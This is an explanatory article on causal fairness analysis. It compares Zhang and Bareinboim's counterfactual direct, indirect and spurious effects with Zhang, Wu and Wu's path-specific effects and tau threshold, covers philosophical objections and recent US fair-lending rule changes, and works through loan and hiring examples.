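# Direct and Indirect Discrimination in Causal Diagrams: Zhang and Bareinboim's Criteria, Faithfulness and the Tau Threshold

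## Background: causal diagrams, two legal ideas and two research groups

Causal fairness analysis is a branch of statistics and computer science that traces a difference in outcomes between two groups to the mechanisms that produced it. The outcome is usually a decision about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or a university place. Researchers draw the variables behind the decision in a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. They then ask how much of the difference is due to each path from a protected attribute to the outcome. A protected attribute is a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination.

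Suppose a bank approves 70 per cent of its white applicants and 50 per cent of its Black applicants. X denotes race, with x0 for the advantaged group and x1 for the disadvantaged one, and Y denotes the bank's decision, with y for approval. The observed gap, which statisticians call the total variation, is P(y given x1) minus P(y given x0), or −0.2. Before calling this gap discrimination, an investigator would want to know whether the bank uses race itself, whether it uses a stand-in for race, such as postal code, and whether it uses something that differs between the groups but that it may have a legitimate reason to consider, such as income.

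Comparing applicants with similar finances can rule out some explanations for a racial gap in mortgage refusals, but not all of them. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, cites evidence that as of 2023 lenders still refused mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants, regardless of credit score, income or loan size. The remaining gap could come from race itself, from postal codes, or from a variable left out of the comparison.

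More data alone does not help either. In *Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (2018), Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim imagine three programs that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. One uses only race, another only prior convictions, and the third only other demographic information. In an artificial population where these features always coincide, all three programs wrongly flag every Black defendant who would not reoffend and no white defendants. Their error rates are therefore identical, even though they use entirely different mechanisms. This example is extreme, but *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) makes the same point generally, that statistical measures alone cannot tell such mechanisms apart, even with unlimited data. Distinguishing them also requires an account of which variables cause which.

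### Diagrams, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal diagram supplies that account. It is a graph without cycles in which an arrow from A to B means that A is a direct cause of B among the variables drawn. Lu Zhang, Yongkai Wu and Xintao Wu (2017), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, illustrate their method with a small loan system in which race can reach the decision in three ways:

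- Race → Loan
- Race → Postal code → Loan
- Race → Income → Loan

The arrow from race to loan is the direct edge. The other two routes are indirect paths. Postal code and income are mediators, which are variables that lie on a path from the protected attribute to the outcome.

Behind the diagram stands a structural causal model, a set of rules that generate the data. Formally it has four parts: background variables U, which factors outside the model determine; observed variables V; a set of functions F, one for each observed variable; and a probability distribution P(U) over the background variables. For the loan system the functions look like this:

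- race ← f₁(u₁)
- postal code ← f₂(race, u₂)
- income ← f₃(race, u₃)
- loan ← f₄(race, postal code, income, u₄)

The term u₃ covers everything apart from race that affects income, from schooling to luck. The diagram has an arrow from each observed variable in a function to the variable that the function determines, so if the bank's function f₄ doesn't include race, there is no direct arrow from race to the bank's decision. A double-headed arrow marks a hidden common cause of two variables.

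Many of a diagram's assumptions come from the arrows it leaves out. With only the three paths above, the loan diagram implies that where people live has no effect on what they earn, which is doubtful for most cities. Adding an arrow from postal code to income would create a fourth path, through both variables, and someone would have to decide whether it counts as discrimination. Researchers differ on where the diagram should come from. Zhang, Wu and Wu assume that an algorithm can learn a correct one from historical records, while Plečko and Bareinboim want domain experts, social scientists and policymakers to help build it.

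An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the rule for one variable with a constant and leaves the other rules unchanged. Setting everyone's race to white in the model and then running the rules for postal code, income and loan gives the approval rate under that intervention. This rate can differ from the approval rate among the white applicants on file, because the file also reflects anything else associated with being white. In the loan diagram the two rates agree, since no arrow points into race. Zhang, Wu and Wu assume throughout that no arrow points into the protected attribute, because they consider it inherent in a person.

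The two rates can differ when there is a confounder, a variable that influences the outcome and is associated with the protected attribute without being caused by it. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017) give a hiring example in *Fairness in Decision-Making*. A company hires only highly educated people. In its society, education also makes people less religious, so the company hires believers less often even though it never considers religion. Religion (X) and hiring (Y) are connected here by a spurious path, which is one that does not follow arrows from X to Y.

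Intervening on race has a fairly concrete meaning for the direct edge, even though no bank can change an applicant's race. Zhang, Wu and Wu describe the direct effect as the expected change in approvals if someone told the bank to treat its Black applicants as white, with everything else about them unchanged. Effects through postal code or income are harder to imagine, because they concern where people would have lived and what they would have earned if their race had been different.

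A counterfactual is a question of this kind about people whose actual history is already on record. To answer it, one infers the background terms that fit the record, changes something in the model, and runs the rules again. Say the bank requires an income of $50,000 from applicants in the north of the city and $60,000 from those in the south, and never considers race. A Black applicant from the south who earns $52,000 gets a refusal. Suppose also that the model implies that, had she been white, she would have lived in the north and earned $61,000. Three questions now have three separate answers:

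1. If the bank had taken her for white, with her address and income as they are, it would still have refused her. Nothing travels along the direct edge.
2. If she had lived where she would have lived as a white applicant, on her actual income, the bank would have approved the loan. This is the path through postal code.
3. If she had earned what she would have earned as a white applicant, at her actual address, the bank would also have approved it. This is the path through income.

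Either change alone reverses the decision, so the two effects add up to more than the effect of both changes together. Zhang, Wu and Wu similarly warn that the direct and indirect effects need not sum to their joint effect. Nobody can check the second or third answer for a single applicant. In practice, researchers estimate averages over groups, under assumptions about the diagram.

The idea of splitting an effect by route is much older than the work on fairness. The geneticist Sewall Wright developed path analysis for linear models in the 1920s and 1930s. In 2001, the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined direct and indirect effects that also apply to nonlinear models. Both research groups build on Pearl's framework.

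### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law has two doctrines that roughly match the split between direct and indirect routes. Disparate treatment doctrine forbids using the protected attribute in a decision, and a claimant can prove a violation by showing that a similar person outside the protected group would have fared better. Under disparate impact doctrine, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it harms members of a protected group, even when nobody intended the harm. The main limit on disparate impact is business necessity, which lets an employer or lender use a criterion correlated with race or sex if the criterion is relevant to the business. Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate the distinction with a 1975 study of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which found a gap of 14 per cent in favour of men. Basing admissions directly on gender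 would be forbidden, but basing them partly on the department to which a student applied might be acceptable, even though gender influences that choice.

The two groups map these ideas onto the diagram differently. Zhang, Wu and Wu start from the legal distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. They define direct discrimination as the effect along the direct edge, and indirect discrimination as the effect along paths that contain a redlining attribute, their term for a variable whose use in the decision cannot be objectively justified. In the loan example, they treat postal code as a redlining attribute and the income path as explainable, so the effect through income does not count as discrimination.

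Zhang and Bareinboim pair disparate treatment with the direct edge and disparate impact with equality of outcomes. They divide the other paths into indirect causal paths and spurious paths. Their measure of the indirect effect covers all the indirect paths together, so in the loan example it would combine the effect through postal code with the effect through income. The later *Causal Fairness Analysis* and *Mind the Gap* (2024) explicitly add business necessity. In *Mind the Gap*, a path outside the scope of business necessity is discriminatory.

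Legal doctrine and causal diagrams match only approximately, and intent is the clearest reason. One bank may use postal codes to keep Black applicants out, and another because they predict default. Both banks' diagrams contain the path Race → Postal code → Loan, with no variable for why the bank chose its rule. In law, the first bank has committed disparate treatment, even though its decision rule has no direct edge from race.

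This distinction has recently become more important for American lenders. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in credit, and from 1977 its implementing regulation, Regulation B, recognised an "effects test", the lending counterpart of disparate impact. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, issued a final rule that removed the test, as Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported. The rule took effect on 21 July. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the new text still covers neutral criteria that a lender deliberately uses as proxies for race. Disparate impact claims also remain available for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and for other kinds of credit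 under some state laws.

The law could change again. The National Fair Housing Alliance has challenged the rule in federal court in Washington, and on 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed a second suit, which Rouzer describes. NCLC represents the plaintiffs in the second suit, so its account of the rule comes from an opponent, though it quotes the regulation directly. For now, an unintended effect through postal code could support a federal claim over a mortgage, but the same claim would be much harder to make over a car loan.

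### Two groups with a shared surname

Lu Zhang, Yongkai Wu and Xintao Wu, then at the University of Arkansas, circulated *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* as a preprint in 2016 and published it in 2017 at IJCAI, an international conference on artificial intelligence. They measure discrimination with path-specific effects. A path-specific effect is the change in the outcome when a change in X is transmitted only along chosen directed paths. The threshold tau comes from their work, and they claim discrimination when the effect along the relevant paths is larger than tau.

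Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim, then at Purdue University, first issued *Fairness in Decision-Making* as a technical report in November 2017. The published version (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. It introduces the counterfactual direct, indirect and spurious effects (Ctf-DE, Ctf-IE and Ctf-SE), one for each kind of path, and does not use tau. Their other 2018 paper, *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. It divides a classifier's error rates in the same three ways and introduces epsilon, a cap on the size of each effect during training.

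| Work | What it measures | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Wu and Wu, preprint 2016, IJCAI 2017 | Path-specific effects on the decision | Tau, above which they claim discrimination |
| Zhang and Bareinboim, AAAI 2018 | Ctf-DE, Ctf-IE and Ctf-SE on the decision | None |
| Zhang and Bareinboim, NeurIPS 2018 | Direct, indirect and spurious effects on error rates | Epsilon, a limit for each path during training |

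The two groups are easy to confuse because both include a Zhang, and the bibliography of the NeurIPS paper adds to the confusion by listing the Arkansas authors as "X. W. Lu Zhang, Yongkai Wu". But the Purdue authors treat the Arkansas work as separate and earlier. In *Fairness in Decision-Making*, Zhang and Bareinboim cite a 2016 analysis by Zhang, Wu and Wu and point out that it assumes the protected attribute has no causes in the diagram, which rules out spurious discrimination.

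Tau and epsilon also serve different purposes. An investigator uses tau to judge the decisions of an existing process, whereas epsilon constrains a classifier still being built and applies to its mistakes, such as predicting that a defendant will reoffend when the defendant would not. Zhang and Bareinboim set epsilon to 0.01 in a test on criminal justice data, but the same number would mean something different as a value of tau.

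An investigator examining the bank's loans can use ideas from both groups, provided the steps come in a sensible order. The investigator first chooses which paths to examine, which settles whether the income route counts against the bank, and then measures the effect along each chosen path. If an effect is zero, the investigator has to check why, because opposite influences can cancel exactly and hide a real arrow in the average. If an effect is not zero, the investigator must set a tolerance and justify it. It makes sense to correct the system only after these steps, by changing the bank's rule or the data from which a program learns it.

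## Deciding which arrows and paths count as discrimination

Zhang and Bareinboim decide which paths count as discrimination by shape alone, while Zhang, Wu and Wu also consider which variables lie on the paths. The two approaches give opposite answers for a bank that looks only at income.

### Sorting paths by shape

Zhang and Bareinboim place every path between X and Y in one of three classes:

- Direct discrimination is the single edge X → Y.
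- Indirect causal discrimination is any longer path whose arrows all point from X towards Y, such as X → W → Y, where W is a mediator.
- Spurious discrimination is every remaining path, such as X ← Z → Y, where Z is a confounder.

These names only describe types of path and don't imply that a path is discriminatory. In the example of the company that hires believers less often, the path through education is classed as spurious discrimination, even though education is a legitimate criterion and the company relies on it as a defence in court.

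That class also includes paths with no confounder. Suppose Black applicants and applicants the bank has refused are both more likely to complain to a regulator. Race → Complaint ← Loan is then such a path between race and the decision. It carries no association in the full data, but it creates one if the investigator studies only people who complained. Zhang and Bareinboim avoid this complication because the spurious paths in every setting they analyse begin with an arrow into X.

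Plečko and Bareinboim turn the three classes into yes-or-no criteria. A variable's parents are its direct causes, and its ancestors are all the variables from which a chain of arrows leads to it. Each criterion is 1 under the following condition and 0 otherwise:

- Structural direct criterion: X ∈ pa(Y), meaning that X is a parent of Y.
- Structural indirect criterion: X ∈ an(pa(Y)), meaning that X is an ancestor of a parent of Y.
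- Structural spurious criterion: X and Y have a common ancestor or share a hidden background cause.

A variable does not count as its own ancestor here. If it did, an X that is a parent of Y would also be an ancestor of a parent of Y, so every direct edge from X to Y would set the indirect criterion to 1.

In their model of university admissions, the probability of applying to a science department is 0.5 for women and 0.5 + λ for men. The probability of admission is 0.1, plus α for men, plus β for science applicants. The direct criterion is 1 when α is not zero, and the indirect criterion is 1 when λ and β are both non-zero. Two different settings produce the same admissions gap of 14 percentage points. With α = 0, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7, the university ignores gender, and men do better only because more of them apply to science, so only the indirect criterion is 1. With α = 0.14 and β = 0,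 the university ignores department and favours men directly, so only the direct criterion is 1.

The criteria apply to the rule the university actually follows, which outsiders rarely know. For Plečko and Bareinboim, an arrow in a diagram means only that one variable may depend on another, so a diagram with an arrow from gender to admission is still correct if α is zero. Drawing an arrow from race to loan is therefore not a claim that anyone discriminated. Whether data can support leaving the arrow out is a separate problem.

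The spurious criterion needs a small correction. Suppose ancestry affects the loan only through race, as in Ancestry → Race → Loan. Ancestry then counts as a common cause of race and the loan, so the criterion equals 1, even though ancestry has no path to the loan that avoids race. It makes sense to also require a path from the common cause to Y that avoids X.

### Redlining attributes

Zhang, Wu and Wu treat the direct edge in the same way, but they count an indirect path only if it contains a redlining attribute, such as postal code. Both groups therefore count Race → Postal code → Loan as indirect discrimination. Zhang and Bareinboim also count Race → Income → Loan, because it is a directed path with a variable in between. Zhang, Wu and Wu call that path explainable, because it is reasonable to refuse a loan to someone with a low income. On their account, the path produces a racial gap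 in lending because some groups tend to earn too little, which excuses the bank but not the employers who underpaid them.

The assumption that race has no causes in the diagram matters for variables such as postal code. Zhang, Wu and Wu draw an arrow from race to postal code. In their template diagram, Plečko and Bareinboim instead put postal code among the confounders, which race does not cause. Landlords and lenders may steer Black families towards certain districts, which supports an arrow from race. But a person's race and address may also both depend on where their grandparents lived, which suggests a common cause.

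If the investigator draws a common cause, the route through postal code is no longer a directed path. Zhang and Bareinboim would count it as spurious discrimination. Under Zhang, Wu and Wu's definition, it would not count as discrimination at all, even though they designed that definition for redlining.

### Justified paths

Plečko and Bareinboim keep their three criteria unchanged and apply business necessity only afterwards, when they divide the observed gap among the mechanisms that produced it. If a court accepts income as a business necessity, the income path remains indirect, but the bank has a defence for it. On the simple loan diagram, this gives the same verdict as calling the path explainable.

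*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) makes justification part of its definition of discrimination. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. In Berkeley admissions, this could be the choice of department. A decision shows "unresolved discrimination" if at least one directed path from the protected attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable.

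They call this the sceptical viewpoint, because every path counts as discrimination until someone justifies it. They also offer a benevolent viewpoint, which allows every path except those through a proxy, a variable that people have marked as an unacceptable stand-in for the protected attribute. The choice matters most for variables that nobody has thought about. If a lender's program uses the type of phone a customer applied from, the sceptical viewpoint counts any path through that variable, while the benevolent viewpoint allows it. Zhang, Wu and Wu's approach to indirect paths is benevolent by default, since it treats a variable as harmless unless someone puts it on the redlining list.

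The rules also disagree about paths with more than one mediator. Suppose that living in a poor district lowers people's earnings, so that the diagram gains the path Race → Postal code → Income → Loan. With postal code as the redlining attribute or proxy, and income as the resolving variable, the verdicts are:

| Path | Zhang and Bareinboim | Zhang, Wu and Wu | Kilbertus and colleagues, sceptical | Kilbertus and colleagues, benevolent |
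|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race → Loan | Direct | Direct | Counts | Allowed |
| Race → Postal code → Loan | Indirect | Indirect | Counts | Counts |
| Race → Income → Loan | Indirect | Explainable | Allowed | Allowed |
| Race → Postal code → Income → Loan | Indirect | Indirect | Allowed | Counts |

The benevolent rule allows the direct edge because the rule covers only proxies. In the template Kilbertus and colleagues use for this rule, the program never receives race itself, so there is no direct edge.

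The last row is harder. Zhang, Wu and Wu count a path as discriminatory if it contains any redlining attribute, whereas the sceptical rule clears a path if it contains any resolving variable. By the redlining definition, a bank that never asks for an address and decides on income alone still discriminates indirectly through postal codes it has never seen. The sceptical rule seems better here if the aim is to judge the bank's own conduct. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that a full treatment would judge the legitimacy of each path separately, but they consider this tedious in practice and label variables instead.

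### How "direct" depends on the variables drawn

An arrow is direct only relative to the other variables in the diagram. In a 2004 experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names. CVs with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Leaving qualifications aside, the obvious diagram of these employers' behaviour is Race → Callback, which represents direct discrimination.

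But the employers never met anyone and learned about race only from the name. An equally accurate diagram is Race → Name → Callback, which has no direct edge from Race to Callback. Switching to this diagram changes the direct criterion from 1 to 0 and the indirect criterion from 0 to 1, even though the employers' behavior is the same. Weinberger (2023) makes this point in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* about a standard diagram of hiring, in which the direct edge could just as easily run through the name on the application.

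Leaving a variable out has the reverse effect. If the investigator's file omits income, the path Race → Income → Loan shrinks to Race → Loan, and a bank that considers only income appears to use race. This is arguably the worse mistake, since it makes a defensible practice look like direct discrimination, the most serious charge.

For a computer program, the fixed list of inputs is a natural place to stop adding variables. The edge from race to the output exists if race is one of those inputs and the output depends on it. A loan officer has no fixed list of inputs, and race affects the officer's decision through a face, a voice or a name, so an analyst can always add another variable between race and the decision.

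Adding a variable to the diagram affects some rules more than others. Under the sceptical rule of Kilbertus and colleagues, an unjustified path counts as discrimination whether or not the name is included. Under the rule of Zhang, Wu and Wu, an analyst who adds the name must also list it as a redlining attribute. Otherwise the employers' behaviour no longer counts as direct discrimination, and it doesn't count as indirect discrimination either. Whether discrimination is classed as direct or indirect can also matter in law, given the recent changes to Regulation B.

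### The objection that race and sex are partly made of their "effects"

All these definitions assume that race is separate from postal code, income and names. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, reject this assumption. They dispute modularity, the requirement that each arrow stand for a separate mechanism that could be changed without altering the rest of the diagram. Without modularity, it makes no sense to switch off one path and measure another.

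They begin with religion, where the problem is easiest to see. Belief in papal infallibility and attendance at Sunday Mass are part of what Catholicism is. The relation is constitutive, like that between a water molecule and its atoms, so a causal arrow from "Catholic" to either one misdescribes it. If a diagram had such arrows, modularity would imply that one could replace Sunday Mass with Saturday Shabbat for all Catholics without changing the meaning of "Catholic" or any of its other effects.

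They argue that the same is true of sex. In the Berkeley diagram, sex causes choice of department. On their view, people's association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means as a social category. An analyst who compares men and women while holding department fixed is then imagining a world in which sex means something else, and may learn little about discrimination in the actual world.

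They support this with a thought experiment about an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes, perhaps because a childhood bully had them. The officer acts irrationally and unkindly, but nobody would put this in the same moral category as rejecting women. They argue that rejecting women is different because sex shapes people's prospects in many areas of life, and causal diagrams represent these patterns as "indirect effects". They conclude that the usual grounds for separating direct from indirect discrimination fail.

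Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, makes a related argument about race. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian puts on white make-up to see how New York treats a white man. She objects to such changes on conceptual rather than practical grounds, because they reduce race to outward signs such as skin colour, when centuries of slavery, segregation and exclusion from housing and jobs built the category. She regards discrimination as a "thick" ethical concept, one that both describes and evaluates an act, so a causal comparison alone can't detect it. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) extends the argument to path-specific effects, where the analyst still switches race at the top of a diagram and then keeps only the effects along paths that someone has deemed fair.

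The objection is strong against the arrow from race to postal code. If segregated housing is part of what it is to be Black in an American city, a bank that lends by postal code is responding to race itself, and calling this "indirect" understates it. The objection is weaker against the direct edge in a computer program. Whether a program's output depends on the field marked "race" is a question about code that we can answer without a theory of what race is. The objection does show, though, that removing this field may leave much of the wrong in place.

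### Replies

One popular reply treats the decision-maker's perception of race as the cause. The legal scholar James Greiner and the statistician Donald Rubin proposed this in 2011. It fits audit experiments well, because researchers change only what the employer believes about an applicant's race. It also fits the direct effect as Zhang, Wu and Wu explain it, since an instruction to treat applicants as white changes nothing about the applicants.

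Weinberger points out that perceived race cannot replace race in the diagram. A hiring manager's perception today did not determine what qualifications the candidate could acquire years ago, and a loan officer's perception did not set the applicant's income. The diagram therefore needs both variables, which gives the path Race → Perceived race → Loan. Under a literal reading of the definitions, the most blatant discrimination then counts as indirect. One solution is to apply the direct criterion to the arrow from perceived race, and to use race itself for the paths through income and postal code.

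In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) raise a different problem. Experiments have found that Black-sounding names also trigger beliefs about a person's social class and criminal record. A researcher who studies prosecutors' decisions must therefore decide whether such beliefs are part of perceiving a defendant as Black or separate factors to hold constant. Holding them constant may remove part of the effect under study. They argue that every test for discrimination depends on a theory of what race is and a view of what fair treatment requires, but they do not claim that such testing is impossible.

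Another proposal, from Weinberger, keeps race in the diagram and treats names as signals of it. The experimenter changes the name to one that the applicant would plausibly have had if white, to show whether race makes a difference along that route. Race can be a social construct without being identical to its signals. For example, a painting's authenticity affects its price because of social conventions, but a buyer still cares whether the painting is authentic, and one can test this by changing what the catalogue says. The proposal works best where a person or institution detects someone's race. Weinberger sets redlining aside as a harder case, so the proposal supports the direct edge more than the path through postal code.

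Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, think that Weinberger's approach leaves race with too little content. To restore modularity, it would have to treat every relevant feature as a signal, including a person's university and social position, leaving little to race beyond appearance and ancestry. They instead put race and its constituents in two separate models. A bird that has learned to peck at red objects will peck at a crimson one, and both "it is red" and "it is crimson" explain why. A causal diagram should not have an arrow from red to crimson, because they describe the same colour at different levels of detail. Similarly, race can be a summary of lower-level facts such as appearance, ancestry, name and education, and changing race means changing some of these facts.

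This works well only if the different ways of changing race have about the same effect on the outcome, and they may not. Replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" on a CV and replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university, both change the race a reader is likely to infer, but employers may react to them differently. Mossé and colleagues think it is largely an empirical question whether the effects are similar enough for race to be a useful cause. If postal code were one of the constituents of race, it would no longer lie on a path from race, and its influence on loans would be part of the effect of race itself.

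They accept that their framework leaves a moral choice open, and a US Supreme Court case shows that this choice can affect whether a court finds discrimination. Discrimination law often uses a "but-for" test, which Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, describe as checking whether a person would have received a different outcome without the protected characteristic. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employer fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired, and found none. Both sides changed his sex and agreed about what the employer would have done, but they disagreed about whether to hold fixed the sex of the people he was attracted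 to or his sexual orientation.

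## Measuring the effect along each path

In *Bostock*, both sides imagined changing a man's sex but disagreed about what should stay the same. Any measure of discrimination has to specify this. Zhang and Bareinboim do so by letting X take one value for the direct edge and another for the mediators, so that only one kind of path carries a change at a time.

### Three counterfactual effects

Take a bank whose decision may depend on race (X), on the applicant's district (W, a mediator) and on the applicant's age (Z, a confounder). The notation works like this:

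- W(x0) is the district where a person would live if white.
- y(x0) is approval if the person were white, with the district that goes with it.
- y(x1, W(x0)) is approval if the bank took the person for Black while the district stayed as it would be for a white person.

With a vertical bar for "among", the three effects are:

- Ctf-DE(x0 to x1 | x) = P(y(x1, W(x0)) | x) − P(y(x0) | x)
- Ctf-IE(x0 to x1 | x) = P(y(x0, W(x1)) | x) − P(y(x0) | x)
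- Ctf-SE(x0 to x1) = P(y(x0) | x1) − P(y | x0)

If white applicants are the group x, the direct effect is how much their approval rate would change if the bank took them for Black but they lived where they live now. The indirect effect is how much it would change if the bank still took them for white but they lived where they would have lived had they been Black. The spurious effect is the difference between the approval rate Black applicants would have had if they had been white and the rate for applicants who really are white. Race doesn't change anyone's age, so any age difference between the two groups would remain.

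The expression y(x1, W(x0)) is a nested counterfactual, because it has one supposition inside another. Nobody can observe its value, because the person would have to be Black to the bank and white to the housing market at the same time.

Each effect is zero if the diagram has no path of the matching kind, so a non-zero effect shows that such a path exists. (A zero effect is weaker evidence, since opposite influences can cancel.)

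Pearl's older natural direct and indirect effects average over the whole population, whereas these measures concern one group at a time. Plečko and Bareinboim, who call them "x-specific" effects, illustrate the difference with a start-up that favours men by 20 percentage points among younger applicants and women by 20 points among older ones. Half the population is older, so the natural direct effect is zero. But most of the women are younger, so the direct effect among them is 3.6 points, meaning that their hiring rate would rise by that much if the company took them for men.

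### The causal explanation formula

To connect the three effects to the observed gap, consider four approval rates:

- Rate A: Black applicants as they are, P(y | x1).
- Rate B: the same people if the bank took them for white, P(y(x0, W(x1)) | x1).
- Rate C: the same people if they had been white and lived accordingly, P(y(x0) | x1).
- Rate D: white applicants as they are, P(y | x0).

The total variation is A − D. Adding and subtracting B and C leaves it unchanged, so it equals (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − D). Each bracket matches one of the definitions:

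- A − B = −Ctf-DE(x1 to x0 | x1)
- B − C = Ctf-IE(x0 to x1 | x1)
- C − D = Ctf-SE(x0 to x1)

The result is what Zhang and Bareinboim call the causal explanation formula:

Total variation = Ctf-SE(x0 to x1) + Ctf-IE(x0 to x1 | x1) − Ctf-DE(x1 to x0 | x1)

It holds for decision rules of any form, because it only adds and subtracts the same quantities.

The direct term runs backwards, from x1 to x0, because of how the definitions choose their starting points. Both the direct and the indirect effect start from a state in which the bank's view of the applicant's race matches the applicant's district, and then change one of the two. Rate B can't be a starting point because the two don't match there. The direct effect therefore has to start from A, where everything is at x1, and the indirect effect from C, where everything is at x0. The minus sign then reverses the direction of the direct term.

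This matters when race and district interact. Suppose a bank approves half of all applicants, except that it approves only 30 per cent of Black applicants from certain districts. Twenty per cent of white applicants and 50 per cent of Black applicants live there, and there is no confounder. White applicants have an approval rate of 0.50 and Black applicants 0.40. The penalty needs both race and district, so the split depends on where the calculation starts:

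| Calculation | Direct | Indirect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula above, starting from Black applicants | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Same formula, starting from white applicants | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Both effects from x0 to x1, with no reversal | −0.04 | 0 | −0.04 |

Without the reversal, 6 of the 10 points disappear. The middle row uses the other version of the formula, Ctf-DE(x0 to x1 | x0) − Ctf-IE(x1 to x0 | x0) − Ctf-SE(x1 to x0).

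Steen and Vansteelandt (2018) explain in *Graphical models for mediation analysis* that an effect with one set of mediators has a purely direct part, a purely indirect part and an interaction. Each two-way split adds the interaction to either the direct or the indirect part. Here the interaction is −0.06. The first row seems the better choice for judging this bank, because its Black applicants would gain the full 10 points without moving house if the bank ignored race.

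### Estimating the effects from records

The bank's files contain rates A and D but not B and C. To estimate those, Zhang and Bareinboim use a template called the standard fairness model. It has arrows from race to district and decision, from district to decision, and from age to both district and decision. Age and race may be associated in any way, including through a hidden common cause. No other pair of variables may have one. Under that assumption, three ordinary frequencies are enough to calculate the effects:

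- approval(x, w, z) is the approval rate of applicants of race x and age group z in district w.
- district(w | x, z) is the share of people of race x and age group z who live in district w.
- age(z | x) is the share of people of race x who are in age group z.

Each effect is a sum over all combinations of w and z:

- Ctf-DE(x0 to x1 | x) = Σ age(z | x) × district(w | x0, z) × [approval(x1, w, z) − approval(x0, w, z)]
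- Ctf-IE(x0 to x1 | x) = Σ age(z | x) × [district(w | x1, z) − district(w | x0, z)] × approval(x0, w, z)
- Ctf-SE(x0 to x1) = Σ [age(z | x1) − age(z | x0)] × district(w | x0, z) × approval(x0, w, z)

Square brackets mark the one factor in each line where race changes. Any method, from regression to neural networks, can be used to estimate the frequencies.

The assumption of no unobserved confounding is harder to satisfy. Suppose family wealth, which the file omits, affects both where people live and whether the bank approves them. A comparison between districts is then partly a comparison between rich and poor families, so the estimated effect of district is wrong.

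No test on the same records can rule this out. Zhang and Bareinboim note that the standard model implies no independence between its variables and therefore fits any data. They present this as a sign of its generality, but it also means that the data can never contradict the model. The formulas also combine the bank's response at one value of race with the district at the other value, and treat the two as independent once age is known. Steen and Vansteelandt call this cross-world independence and point out that no study design, not even a randomised experiment, can verify it.

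If hidden confounding seems likely, an investigator can calculate a range for each effect instead of a single number, as *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) and *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) do. Zhang and Bareinboim also identify the effects from an experiment that records the natural value of X before changing it. A tester could run this experiment on the race field of an application form, but not on race itself.

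### A worked loan example

Let z = 1 for applicants over 40 and w = 1 for those who live in a district that the bank marks down. Sixty per cent of white applicants and 40 per cent of Black applicants are over 40. Whatever their age, 20 per cent of white applicants and 50 per cent of Black applicants live in a marked-down district. With x = 0 for white and x = 1 for Black, the bank's rule is:

P(approval) = 0.5 + 0.2z − 0.2w − 0.04x

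The direct effect is −0.04, because race lowers the probability by that amount at every age and in every district. For the indirect effect, the share living in marked-down districts rises by 0.3, and each such address costs 0.2, which gives −0.06. The share over 40 falls by 0.2, and being over 40 is worth 0.2, so the spurious effect is −0.04. The four rates agree:

| Rate | Approval | Change from the row above |
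|---|---|---|
| A: Black applicants as they are | 0.44 | |
| B: if the bank took them for white | 0.48 | +0.04 |
| C: if they also lived where they would have lived as white people | 0.54 | +0.06 |
| D: white applicants as they are | 0.58 | +0.04 |

The total gap is −0.14. If the bank stopped using race and changed nothing else, 10 of the 14 points would remain.

This rule has no interactions, so both versions of the explanation formula give the same answer. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that in linear models the direct, indirect and spurious effects add up to the gap without reversing any terms.

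If age, a confounder in this example, were missing from the file, the investigator would report twice as much direct discrimination as there is. Black and white applicants from the same district differ in approval by −0.08 on average, of which −0.04 is the true direct effect and −0.04 comes from age.

### The religious hiring case

The measures also apply to the company that hires only highly educated people and so hires fewer believers. Zhang and Bareinboim simulate 5,000 applicants, where W indicates whether each one lives near a religious institution. The hiring gap between believers and non-believers is −1, the largest possible. The spurious effect is also −1, and the direct and indirect effects are zero.

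Older measures give a total effect of −0.014, a natural direct effect of 0.015 and a natural indirect effect of 0.02. The controlled direct effect, which is the effect of changing religion while holding the other variables at fixed values, is zero. These figures are correct, since religion never influenced a hiring decision, but a court given only these figures could not explain the complete split between believers and non-believers.

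Quantitative input influence measures how the average outcome changes when an input is randomised. The paper reports a value of −0.33 and lists it among results that are "statistically zero", but by the paper's own proof it should be exactly zero here.

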